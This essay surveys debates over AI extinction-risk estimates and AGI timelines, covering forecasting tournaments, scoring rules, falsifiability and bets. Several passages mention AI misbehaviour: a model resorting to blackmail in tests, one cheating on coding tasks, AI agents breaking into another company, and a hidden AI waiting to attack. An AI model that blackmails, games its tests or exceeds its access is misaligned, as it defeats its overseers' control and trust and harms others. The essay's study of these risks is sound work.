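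Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the participants' reasons included hardly any quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anyone might have offered. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

Some of the gap may come from people defining the outcome differently. A participant in the follow-up wrote that many of the sceptics thought AI could be the biggest event of the century but didn't expect literally everyone to die. He put his own p(doom) at 20 to 30% and literal extinction below 5%. This makes the experts' disagreement look less absurd, but it doesn't explain why their answers to one question, with one definition, had an interquartile range of 0.25% to 12%.

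The two groups' estimates are much closer when the event is more familiar. In May and June 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62% and the superforecasters' was 70%, so the superforecasters are evidently not just dismissive of AI. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks are familiar precedents for such an event, while an AI takeover has none. The agreement fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, though it is hard to know how much of it comes from this difference in familiarity.

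They give surveys less credit than the tournament, which at least published its participants' reasoning. They think policymakers should ignore a survey that only adds up researchers' answers, since those who didn't reply may think differently and those who did may share the same biases. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Better sampling would settle what researchers believe, but it can't give them evidence they lack. The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and nobody can tell from the medians alone whether researchers had learned something or had become more worried.

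The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer as "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number comes to mind first. People associate percentages with everyday chances and "one in X" with lotteries. Experts may be less affected by wording than these members of the public, but most published p(doom) figures are percentages.

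Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, they gave 2098, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Narayanan and Kapoor are still more hopeful about forecasting dates than about estimating the probability of extinction, because a forecaster can pick a narrow milestone and check the result. In 2024 they agreed with Metaculus's 96% probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. But the question defined parity as passing exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought meeting such a weak definition would mean little for policy.

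### A probability of 17.42%

When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in autumn 2026, they wrote that the new estimates of extinction risk were no more rigorous than those of 2024, though p(doom) now had far more influence on politics. The reissue was mainly for policymakers, who may not realise that nobody has validated the methods behind the figures. It didn't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or ask campaigners to give up probabilities. Both writers stressed that they like forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its regular survey of AI experts, work he considers extremely valuable.

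Most people who give a p(doom) don't publish a calculation that readers could check. Liam Robins, who was a mathematics student at George Washington University when he began his calculation, does. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) started from Shapira's list of 11 claims that a person might use to reject the case for doom. He gave a 15% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2040 and a 20% chance that people could learn to make superintelligence safe. He admitted that another number, an 80% chance of a good future if people do learn to make it safe, was based on "nothing but vibes".

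Combining the claims gave him a 30.63% chance of doom. He then reduced this for three reasons: past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters thought the risk was low, and AI developers and government officials seemed calm. He gave each reason a multiplier:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276.

He later raised the starting figure to 37.5%, which made the answer 3.38%. He began at 3% and finished at 8% in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira's recorded debate with him.

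By August 2026, Robins's estimate had risen to 17.42%, about five times his 3.38% of a year before (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, 2026). He had changed some of his inputs. He was less inclined to think that intelligence makes a machine good, after recent AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong. He also raised the chance that people would catch a dangerous AI in time, from 20% to 30%, because governments and companies had responded to recent incidents. Overall, his figure before any discount rose from 37.5% to 42.22%.

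The discount changed much more. He dropped the multiplier for failed prophecies, because most of the prophets had been cranks and because nobody would have survived a correct prediction to record it. He dropped the one for calm insiders as well, since many insiders were now raising the alarm. In place of the superforecasters' multiplier he used an average, with 60% of the weight on their estimate of 0.88% and 40% on his own:

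0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Robins's new inputs would have raised his estimate from 3.38% to only 3.80% if he had kept his old multipliers. His new method would have given 15.5% even with the old inputs. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the discount, as he says. The only new information was the insiders' change of tone.

He also calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. Raising it to 80% would lower the answer from 17.42% to about 9%. Averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities, a method he considered, would lower it to about 4%. The two probabilities also refer to different events, since the superforecasters' 0.88% was their estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. These choices make even the first digit of 17.42% uncertain.

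Splitting a forecast into steps doesn't by itself make it more reliable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. titotal thinks Silver probably went wrong by overlooking how closely the stages were related, since a candidate who gets through the early ones is likely to do well later. The claims in Robins's list may also be related. For example, if companies can't recognise a dangerous AI, they may not be able to make one safe.

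Robins has nevertheless explained his process and evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to do. Readers can see that his conclusion depends on how much he trusts superforecasters, and they can give superforecasters a different weight. They can't do this with Hubinger's 10% or Khan's 15%.

### Does unreliability favour the sceptics?

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the original essay that its authors make forecasts too. They believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. She thinks they have a model of the future in mind, as everyone does, and that declining to put numbers on it only makes it harder to examine.

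Hickman doesn't think a missing reference class should stop anyone from making a forecast. James Acton, writing for Metaculus about nuclear war, compared his task to predicting a modern American election from the results of those held before 1804. He thought the forecast was worth attempting, partly because forecasting makes people ask which events would raise the danger, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people can list warning signs without estimating a probability of extinction. Hickman partly agrees, since she says identifying the warning signs matters more than the exact spread of p(doom) figures.

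Her best argument is that numbers show how two people would respond to news. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. AI then enables a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and she had given it 80%, so he raises his estimate of extinction to one in a thousand and she raises hers only to 10.2%.

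The sceptic's figures don't fit together. If he gave the attack a 1% chance, and would put extinction at one in a thousand after it, then this possibility alone contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, to his overall risk. That is ten times the total he started with. The mistake is Hickman's, but it supports her case, because it would have been almost impossible to spot if the sceptic had gone from "negligible" to "a bit worrying". Numbers without any data behind them can still show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent, although they can't show which belief is wrong.

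Narayanan and Kapoor had also complained that the tournament might produce different figures if repeated. Hickman calls this a feature because forecasts should change with events, as Metaculus's did in the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. That is a good answer when news causes the change, but it doesn't address the drop in the college graduates' median, which fell by a factor of 600,000 because of how the institute asked the question.

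Another reply came from a reader of the essay, who asked whether the uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions are unnecessary. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. LeCun's estimate of 0.01% rests on no better reference class than Hinton's 10%.

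Even a moderate estimate such as 5% needs evidence. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a major eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. titotal can correct Ed only because geologists have studied Yellowstone, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI. The example shows that ignorance doesn't justify an estimate of 5%, but we can't tell from it whether 5% is too high or too low for AI risk.

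Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. People who want the state to restrict others' freedom must justify the probabilities they rely on, they say, and a low estimate used to argue for restrictions would deserve the same scrutiny. But this burden of proof has no bearing on how large the risk is. People who fear AI can also apply the same principle to AI companies, which they think are exposing everyone else to a danger that nobody agreed to. The lack of evidence is therefore a strong argument against a government ban justified by a "10%" risk, but a much weaker reason to assume that the risk is tiny.

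### Probability and confidence

An official who gets an estimate of 10% still needs to know how much confidence to place in it. Jeffrey Friedman, who led the study of rounded forecasts, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser separate this confidence from the probability itself and divide it into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk differ widely. The tournament's results support at least the point about differing opinions.

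Confidence can affect a decision even when the probability stays the same. The safety measure in the earlier example costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost 100. One official knows the risk is 10%, so she buys the measure. It prevents an expected loss of 5 units, leaving her 4 units better off on average.

Her colleague thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. His average is also 10%, and if he has to decide today he should buy the measure too, for the same expected gain of 4. But he would do better to find out which figure is right. If the risk turns out to be 0.1%, he can save his money and gain nothing. If it is 19.9%, he buys the measure and gains 9.95 − 1 = 8.95. His expected gain is then

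½ × 0 + ½ × 8.95 = 4.475.

He should be willing to pay up to 0.475 units for a study that settles the question, while she should pay nothing for it. If the disaster could strike before the study is finished, waiting is risky, and he may have to buy the measure anyway.

With AI, it isn't clear what study he could commission. Participants in the tournament argued for months, with money for the most persuasive, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there is much evidence that could shift anyone's view in either direction. Hickman expects events to change minds, and there were many in 2026, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, Hugging Face. Robins followed these events closely, and his estimate before any discount rose by less than five percentage points.

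## Can such a forecast be proved wrong?

Robins's estimate changed so little after a year of break-ins and resignations that a sceptic might ask what would prove him wrong. Harford remarks that Tetlock's remedy of setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the event is the death of all humans. Waiting is more useful for testing forecasts of when AGI will be built, since people should still be alive at the end of 2027 to check whether anyone has built it, though one result proves less than most people expect.

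### Why a forecaster should say what she believes

Researchers grade forecasts with formulas called scoring rules. Friedman and colleagues used one called the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Another, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of *p* scores ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. This score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A forecast of 10% scores −2.303 if the event happens and −0.105 if it doesn't.

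Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. Suppose she believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*. Her expected Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Her announcement doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she announces *q*. Her expected logarithmic score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when *p* = *q*, so this score also peaks at the honest answer.

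Some natural-looking scoring rules reward lying. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed the risk was 10% but announced a probability *p* would expect a penalty of 0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. She would do best to announce 0%, because the expected penalty is smallest when *p* = 0.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters to give higher probabilities. Anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Metaculus adopted the rule partly for this reason. Giving too high a probability to something that doesn't happen lowers the score very little. They conclude that a forecaster with only a range in mind should rationally report the higher end.

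Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% has an overall credence of 5.05%, the average of the two. The table gives the scores she should expect for three possible announcements.

| She announces | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.350 | 0.0504 |
| 5.05% | −0.200 | 0.0479 |
| 10% | −0.216 | 0.0504 |

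Her honest forecast of 5.05% has the best expected score under both rules. The logarithmic score penalizes erring high about one-ninth as much as erring low, while the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean, and say that what people intuitively call a true belief may be closer to the median. The two can differ widely. If she thought the risk was either 0.1% or 10%, and that 0.1% was four times as likely, her median would be 0.1% and her mean 2.08%. But she needs the mean to make a decision. The safety measure in the earlier examples was worth buying if the risk was above 2%, so she should buy it. If she used her median, she would wrongly decide not to.

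A forecaster who cares only about scores she will live to see has the opposite temptation. She will be scored only if people survive, and her score will then be ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is zero. A proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score depends on both outcomes being scorable, but nobody would be left to score a forecast after extinction. Both incentives may matter little, since hardly anyone expects to be scored on a forecast about 2100.

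### How much one miss proves

Suppose forecaster A gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and forecaster B gives 10%. You have no idea which of them is the better guide, so you start at even odds. The year ends without AGI. A had given this outcome 50% and B had given it 90%, so the odds of A against B become

0.5 : 0.9 = 5 : 9.

Your confidence that A is the better guide falls from 50% to about 36%, which is enough to give B a little more weight but hardly enough to ignore A.

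If AGI had arrived, the odds would have moved to 5 to 1 in A's favour, because B had called it unlikely. After one miss, three more of the same size, on unrelated questions, would bring the odds against A to about 10 to 1. But forecasts about AI are seldom unrelated. Someone who expects one milestone too early will probably expect the next too early, so four misses may come from one mistake.

A median date is even harder to prove wrong, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see about half her median dates pass without the event. Someone who gives a 95% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is taking a real risk. If that year ends without AGI, a reader who had considered her and B equally credible should favor B, who gave a 10% chance, by 18 to 1.

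The same calculation provides very little evidence when the forecast is a modest probability of doom. If humanity survives to 2036, a person who started at even odds between Hubinger's 10% and somebody else's 1% should favor the 1% by only 11 to 10. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks what outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was mistaken. Survival would be some evidence, moving even odds between 30% and 1% to about 10 to 7 in favor of the 1%, but it would come too late to help anyone decide what to do about AI.

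Yudkowsky's figure of over 95% is much easier to refute than Hubinger's. If somebody built superhuman AI and people survived it, a reader who had thought risks of 95% and 1% equally likely to be right would then favour 1% by about 20 to 1. Yudkowsky's figure is conditional on such AI being built, so the fact that nobody has built it doesn't count against his forecast.

### The hundred million forecasts

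People who can't score a forecast may try to judge the forecaster by her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. The first might have the better overall record because she forecasts everyday events slightly more accurately, yet still overestimate the probability of very rare events by a factor of thousands. They argue that no scoring rule adequately penalises such overestimates.

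They support the claim with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-thousand event a 1% chance. F is therefore the better forecaster, but each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

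G's floor is ε = 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below the floor, and for those F's expected advantage is roughly ε in logarithmic score, or ε² in Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε² or ε³. Individual scores also vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*). For this error to be smaller than F's advantage, *N* must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

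These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so F can easily lose if she gets a harder set by chance. If both answer the same questions, they score the same on the 99% where they agree, and luck on those questions cancels out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't give the calculation for shared questions, but it is short. On a question where the true probability *p* is below ε, F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is

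*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)],

which averages about ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the gap between their scores is also about 0.0025. If only 1% of questions are this rare, both numbers fall to about 0.000025 per question. F has a 95% chance of finishing ahead once her average lead is 1.645 standard errors, which requires

*N* ≈ 1.645² × variance / (average lead)².

That gives about 108,000 questions, or about 1,080 if every question has a true probability under 1%. The Brier score gives similar results.

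| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with probabilities under 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million, she expects about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If her figures were right, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

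A habit of overestimating rare events can be detected, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it "empirically undetectable". Somebody would have to write a thousand questions about unlikely events, all resolving within a few months, and put them all to the same forecasters. The results could expose a forecaster who never gives anything, including extinction, a probability below 1%.

A record of forecasting floods and coups, even a perfect one, would be much less help in judging Hubinger, because it would not test his belief that AI is dangerous in a way that other technologies aren't. He doesn't think extinction from AI is an ordinary freak event that should be given a 10% chance out of caution.

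Forecasting skill can fail to carry over even within one subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have done worse on the politics and culture around it. Whether companies and governments will control a dangerous AI depends partly on politics, so a good record on dates would not be enough reason to trust someone's p(doom).

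### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

Some critics object to the theory behind the numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in a CNN article carried by Scripps News in September 2026 that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The article contrasts the extinction forecast with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check whether Musk's company has a working vehicle or a lander, and it has neither.

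Nobody can check forecasts of extinction in the same way, because the people who make them don't commit to a particular way it would happen. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, explains how hard it would be to make and spread a virus that killed everyone. Nate Soares can accept both points without lowering his estimate, since he expects a superintelligence to find methods that people can't imagine. Xing calls appeals to such methods "handwaving".

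Soares is right that a prediction can be sound without the details. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how. But the beginner can rely on a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and we have no such record for superintelligence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more detailed case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask what the book's theory predicts about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, without demanding an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory with no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee that language models would be fairly easy to make friendly, and then insisted that their theory had allowed for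 it all along.

Barnett and colleagues also treat this friendliness as evidence against the theory. They think the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI plotting to kill them, but hardly any of the millions who use AI every day do. If they are right about what the theory predicts, they can't also say that it makes no predictions about weaker systems. Their complaint applies better to the theory's defenders, who didn't specify in advance how much good behaviour would change their minds.

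Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots over and over until they sound friendly, so a friendly answer reveals little about what the system would do with more power. If friendly chat is 99% likely under both theories, seeing it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in either one. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Sharing them is consistent with a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people dismiss the plot after long experience of coworkers sharing food, whereas they have only a few years' experience of capable AI and none of AI that could overpower them.

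Examples of bad behaviour by AI models have not settled the argument either. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail in tests and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and say a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are distinctly human. Neither side had specified beforehand which misdeeds would count as alien and which as human, so each could say the evidence supported its view after seeing it.

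Defenders of the doom theory also point to predictions made before the current chatbots. While most people thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes or expected a set of separate tools, those who feared it predicted general systems that act as agents. The defenders argue that a theory can be tested only against a particular rival. Those who feared AI have predicted better than those who expected little from it, but their record doesn't show whether they are more accurate than optimists who expected the same machines and a good outcome. If two theories give the same predictions for everything before the final outcome, the defenders say, they are equally unfalsifiable.

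That symmetry holds only while both theories give the same probabilities. Suppose one theory gives a 95% chance that the next generation of AI will be easy to control, while another allows either result and gives 50%. If the systems turn out easy to control, the odds in favour of the first theory almost double. A theory that allows every result is never refuted outright, but it becomes less likely relative to a bolder rival each time the rival is right. Such a result counts in the optimists' favour only if they too made their prediction beforehand.

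McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find questions on which the two sides would make different predictions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers ought to be informative about the larger risk. Molly Hickman, who supplied the earlier example of a cyberattack on the power grid, was one of the researchers. A good question for this purpose has to resolve soon and change the forecaster's mind when it does. If someone's p(doom) is 10%, and she says she would raise it to 20% after a particular event and lower it to 5% otherwise, she must give that event a one-in-three chance, because

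⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 5% = 10%.

Other people can then find out within a year or two whether she was wrong about the event, and they can hold her to the change she promised. They still can't check whether 20% was the right new probability.

The Cosmos Institute would drop p(doom) and keep smaller claims, such as a prediction that a certain training method will make models deceptive. It compares these claims to hospital admission figures from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A researcher who put the death rate among infected people at 10% instead of 1% would soon have discovered the error, because hospital data fed into models that others could test against actual deaths. No tested model converts evidence of a deceptive chatbot in a laboratory into a probability of extinction.

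### Predicting the other forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. In theory, if every participant expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, each can best predict their answers by looking for the truth herself. In a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

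Narayanan and Kapoor think reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will answer, is poorly suited to extinction. It assumes that people who put in more effort get closer to the right answer, and they doubt there is enough evidence to find. It also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say. The first tournament published its medians, so participants in the next one can start from those. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 8% but expects a group of superforecasters to repeat their published 0.38%. If her pay depends on matching them, she should answer 0.38%.

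Estimates might then move closer together from one tournament to the next without anybody learning anything about AI, so the growing agreement would not be a sign of accuracy.

### Smaller disasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters. Every week, according to the institute's *AIRO* (2026), each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

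The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The models' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 2% by 2050. The models' forecasts also differed, with Opus 5 at 1.5% and Astra at 7.5%. Twelve days after the launch, Harford reported the 2050 figure as under 5%, perhaps because it had changed in a weekly update.

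Nobody can score those numbers soon, but AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford sees this as an advantage, because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger risks. The probabilities also limit one another. Any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity kills more than 100,000 people, so someone who accepts a 3% chance of the smaller disaster by 2030 can't consistently give the larger one 5% by the same date.

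How much people can learn from the smaller harms depends on how AI would become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between the time when AI is too weak to win a fight with humanity and the time when it would win. They compare AIs to captive dragons that may grow slowly but will still roast their keepers once grown. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AI is about as hard to control as Microsoft is now and no more able to take over the world. They think people would notice and correct problems during that stage.

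Barnett and colleagues would see a decade without serious incidents as good evidence of safety, but Yudkowsky and Soares would see it as much weaker evidence, because an AI waiting for the right moment to attack would also cause few incidents. Forecasts of smaller harms can show whether a forecaster understands accidents and cyberattacks, but they are a poor test of someone who expects the first serious attack to kill everyone.

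The models do have a record on ordinary questions, and in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench. They also don't get tired, so they would be good candidates for answering a thousand questions about rare events. Their conditional forecasts deserve more caution. Assuming faster AI progress than each model had forecast raised the forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a test by the institute, about a year earlier, in which AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

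### Bets on the end of the world

Unlike a bookmaker who sets bad odds, a person who names a bad p(doom) doesn't lose money. An ordinary bet, with both sides paying up at the end, wouldn't fix this, because nobody can collect after an extinction and so the person who expects doom could only lose.

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings after human extinction, so Caplan, who thought the world would survive, paid him $100 upfront. If AI has not wiped out humanity by the deadline, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

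The chance of doom by 2030 implied by Yudkowsky's bet depends on the interest rate at which he could have borrowed elsewhere. He received $100 and, if his credence in doom was *p*, expected to repay $200(1 − *p*). Ignoring interest, he could expect to gain only if *p* was over one half. But he also had the use of the money for thirteen years, and doubling over that period works out at about 5.5% a year above inflation, a rate that many people pay on ordinary loans. If he could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the bet was worth taking at any credence over about 35%. If borrowing would have cost him more than 5.5% above inflation, he could have taken the bet without believing in doom at all.

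Lower probabilities are even harder to bet on. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade should be willing to borrow $100 now and, if she survives, repay about $111 plus ordinary interest at the end of the decade. The extra $11 adds roughly one percentage point a year to the interest rate. A sceptic might reasonably want more than that to cover the risk of default, especially when lending for ten years to someone who thinks she might die before repaying. The two can sincerely disagree about the risk of extinction and still find no bet they would both accept.

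A bet on the date of AGI has none of these problems, because whichever side wins can collect. The two sides only need to agree beforehand on what counts as AGI and who decides.

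## Why do some who expect catastrophe decline to name odds or years?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has bet on the end of the world, but he usually refuses to say when he expects it. He explains why most fully in a reply to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked her to estimate when AI would be able to transform the world. She compared the computing power such an AI might need with what biology uses. Her report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

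Yudkowsky expected AI sooner but didn't give a date of his own. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote an imaginary dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters, and argued that calculating timelines from biology never works.

### A good graph and a wrong date

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI around then. The supercomputers he predicted arrived in 2008, but they did not bring human-level AI.

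Yudkowsky explains that the date depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast people learn to build minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190. If destroying the world takes an IQ of 200 today, the danger starts in 10 × 1.5 = 15 years. If it takes 250, the danger starts in 90 years. Anyone who believes the law should worry, but they can't get a date from it without knowing today's minimum.

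Cotra dealt with her ignorance by making several estimates and giving wide ranges. Yudkowsky thinks this made things worse, because a long report full of alternative calculations gives readers more faith in a method that she should have thrown out. He also cites a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that people always forecast strong AI for thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median around 2050, fits this rule. The match is suspicious but proves little, since a sound method could have produced the same date, and Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents make this point.

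### What naming a year might do

When a character in the dialogue asks Yudkowsky about his timeline, he calls naming particular years a "cognitively harmful sort of activity". He has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities "for fear that my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He worries that once he has stated a number, he will reason from it instead of from the intuitions that produced it.

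He offers no evidence for this, and evidence would be hard to get because nobody can score an intuition that a person never puts into words. Friedman and colleagues could show that percentages contain more information than vague phrases because they had the percentages to score.

Yudkowsky also says, from his own experience, that AGI timelines are bad for people's mental health, and he fears that others have weaker defences than he does. That would be a reason to withhold his forecasts even if they were excellent. The concern fits awkwardly with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is also likely to distress readers, though a specific year might be worse because they can count down to it.

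Explaining a date may also mean revealing ideas. He mentions a technique for training AI in smaller pieces as an example of what might make Cotra's figures obsolete. He adds that he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he thought it promising, because he doesn't want to help anyone build AGI sooner.

Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) partly because of how people use it. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he thinks the number serves as a "weird astrological sign" and doesn't help anyone think about the underlying questions. He would settle those questions first and guess at the overall probability only at the end.

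But he concedes that his actions seem to imply a median timeline of "well before 2050", and that he must have some implicit probability distribution or be acting incoherently.

He makes another concession when his opponents ask how their estimate can be both meaningless and too late, as he has claimed. He admits that there is "some justice" in this objection and separates the two criticisms. He says that the biological method reveals very little about when AGI will arrive, and that his own model of AI makes him think their dates are too late. The second criticism is itself a forecast about timing, and it doesn't follow from the first.

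### A certain end on an unknown date

Yudkowsky had made the historical case against dates four years earlier, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. If the inventors were this wrong, Yudkowsky argues, people who know less have little hope of doing better. He thinks people can rarely time such a development confidently more than a year or two ahead.

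Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 to 90% on a test of common sense about ambiguous sentences, where the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a new system reached about 70%. The second prediction still held, but Yudkowsky complained that people who couldn't readily say what was impossible in two years had been sure about the next few decades.

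Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson from the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts survey. The gap was even wider in an earlier round, at 44 years for tasks and 121 for occupations. He thinks this happens when people have to give an estimate they can't make. One of his readers suggests instead that the order of the questions may have caused the gap. The researchers who dated the automation of all occupations had first dated a series of increasingly difficult ones, and may have made each answer later than the last to stay consistent.

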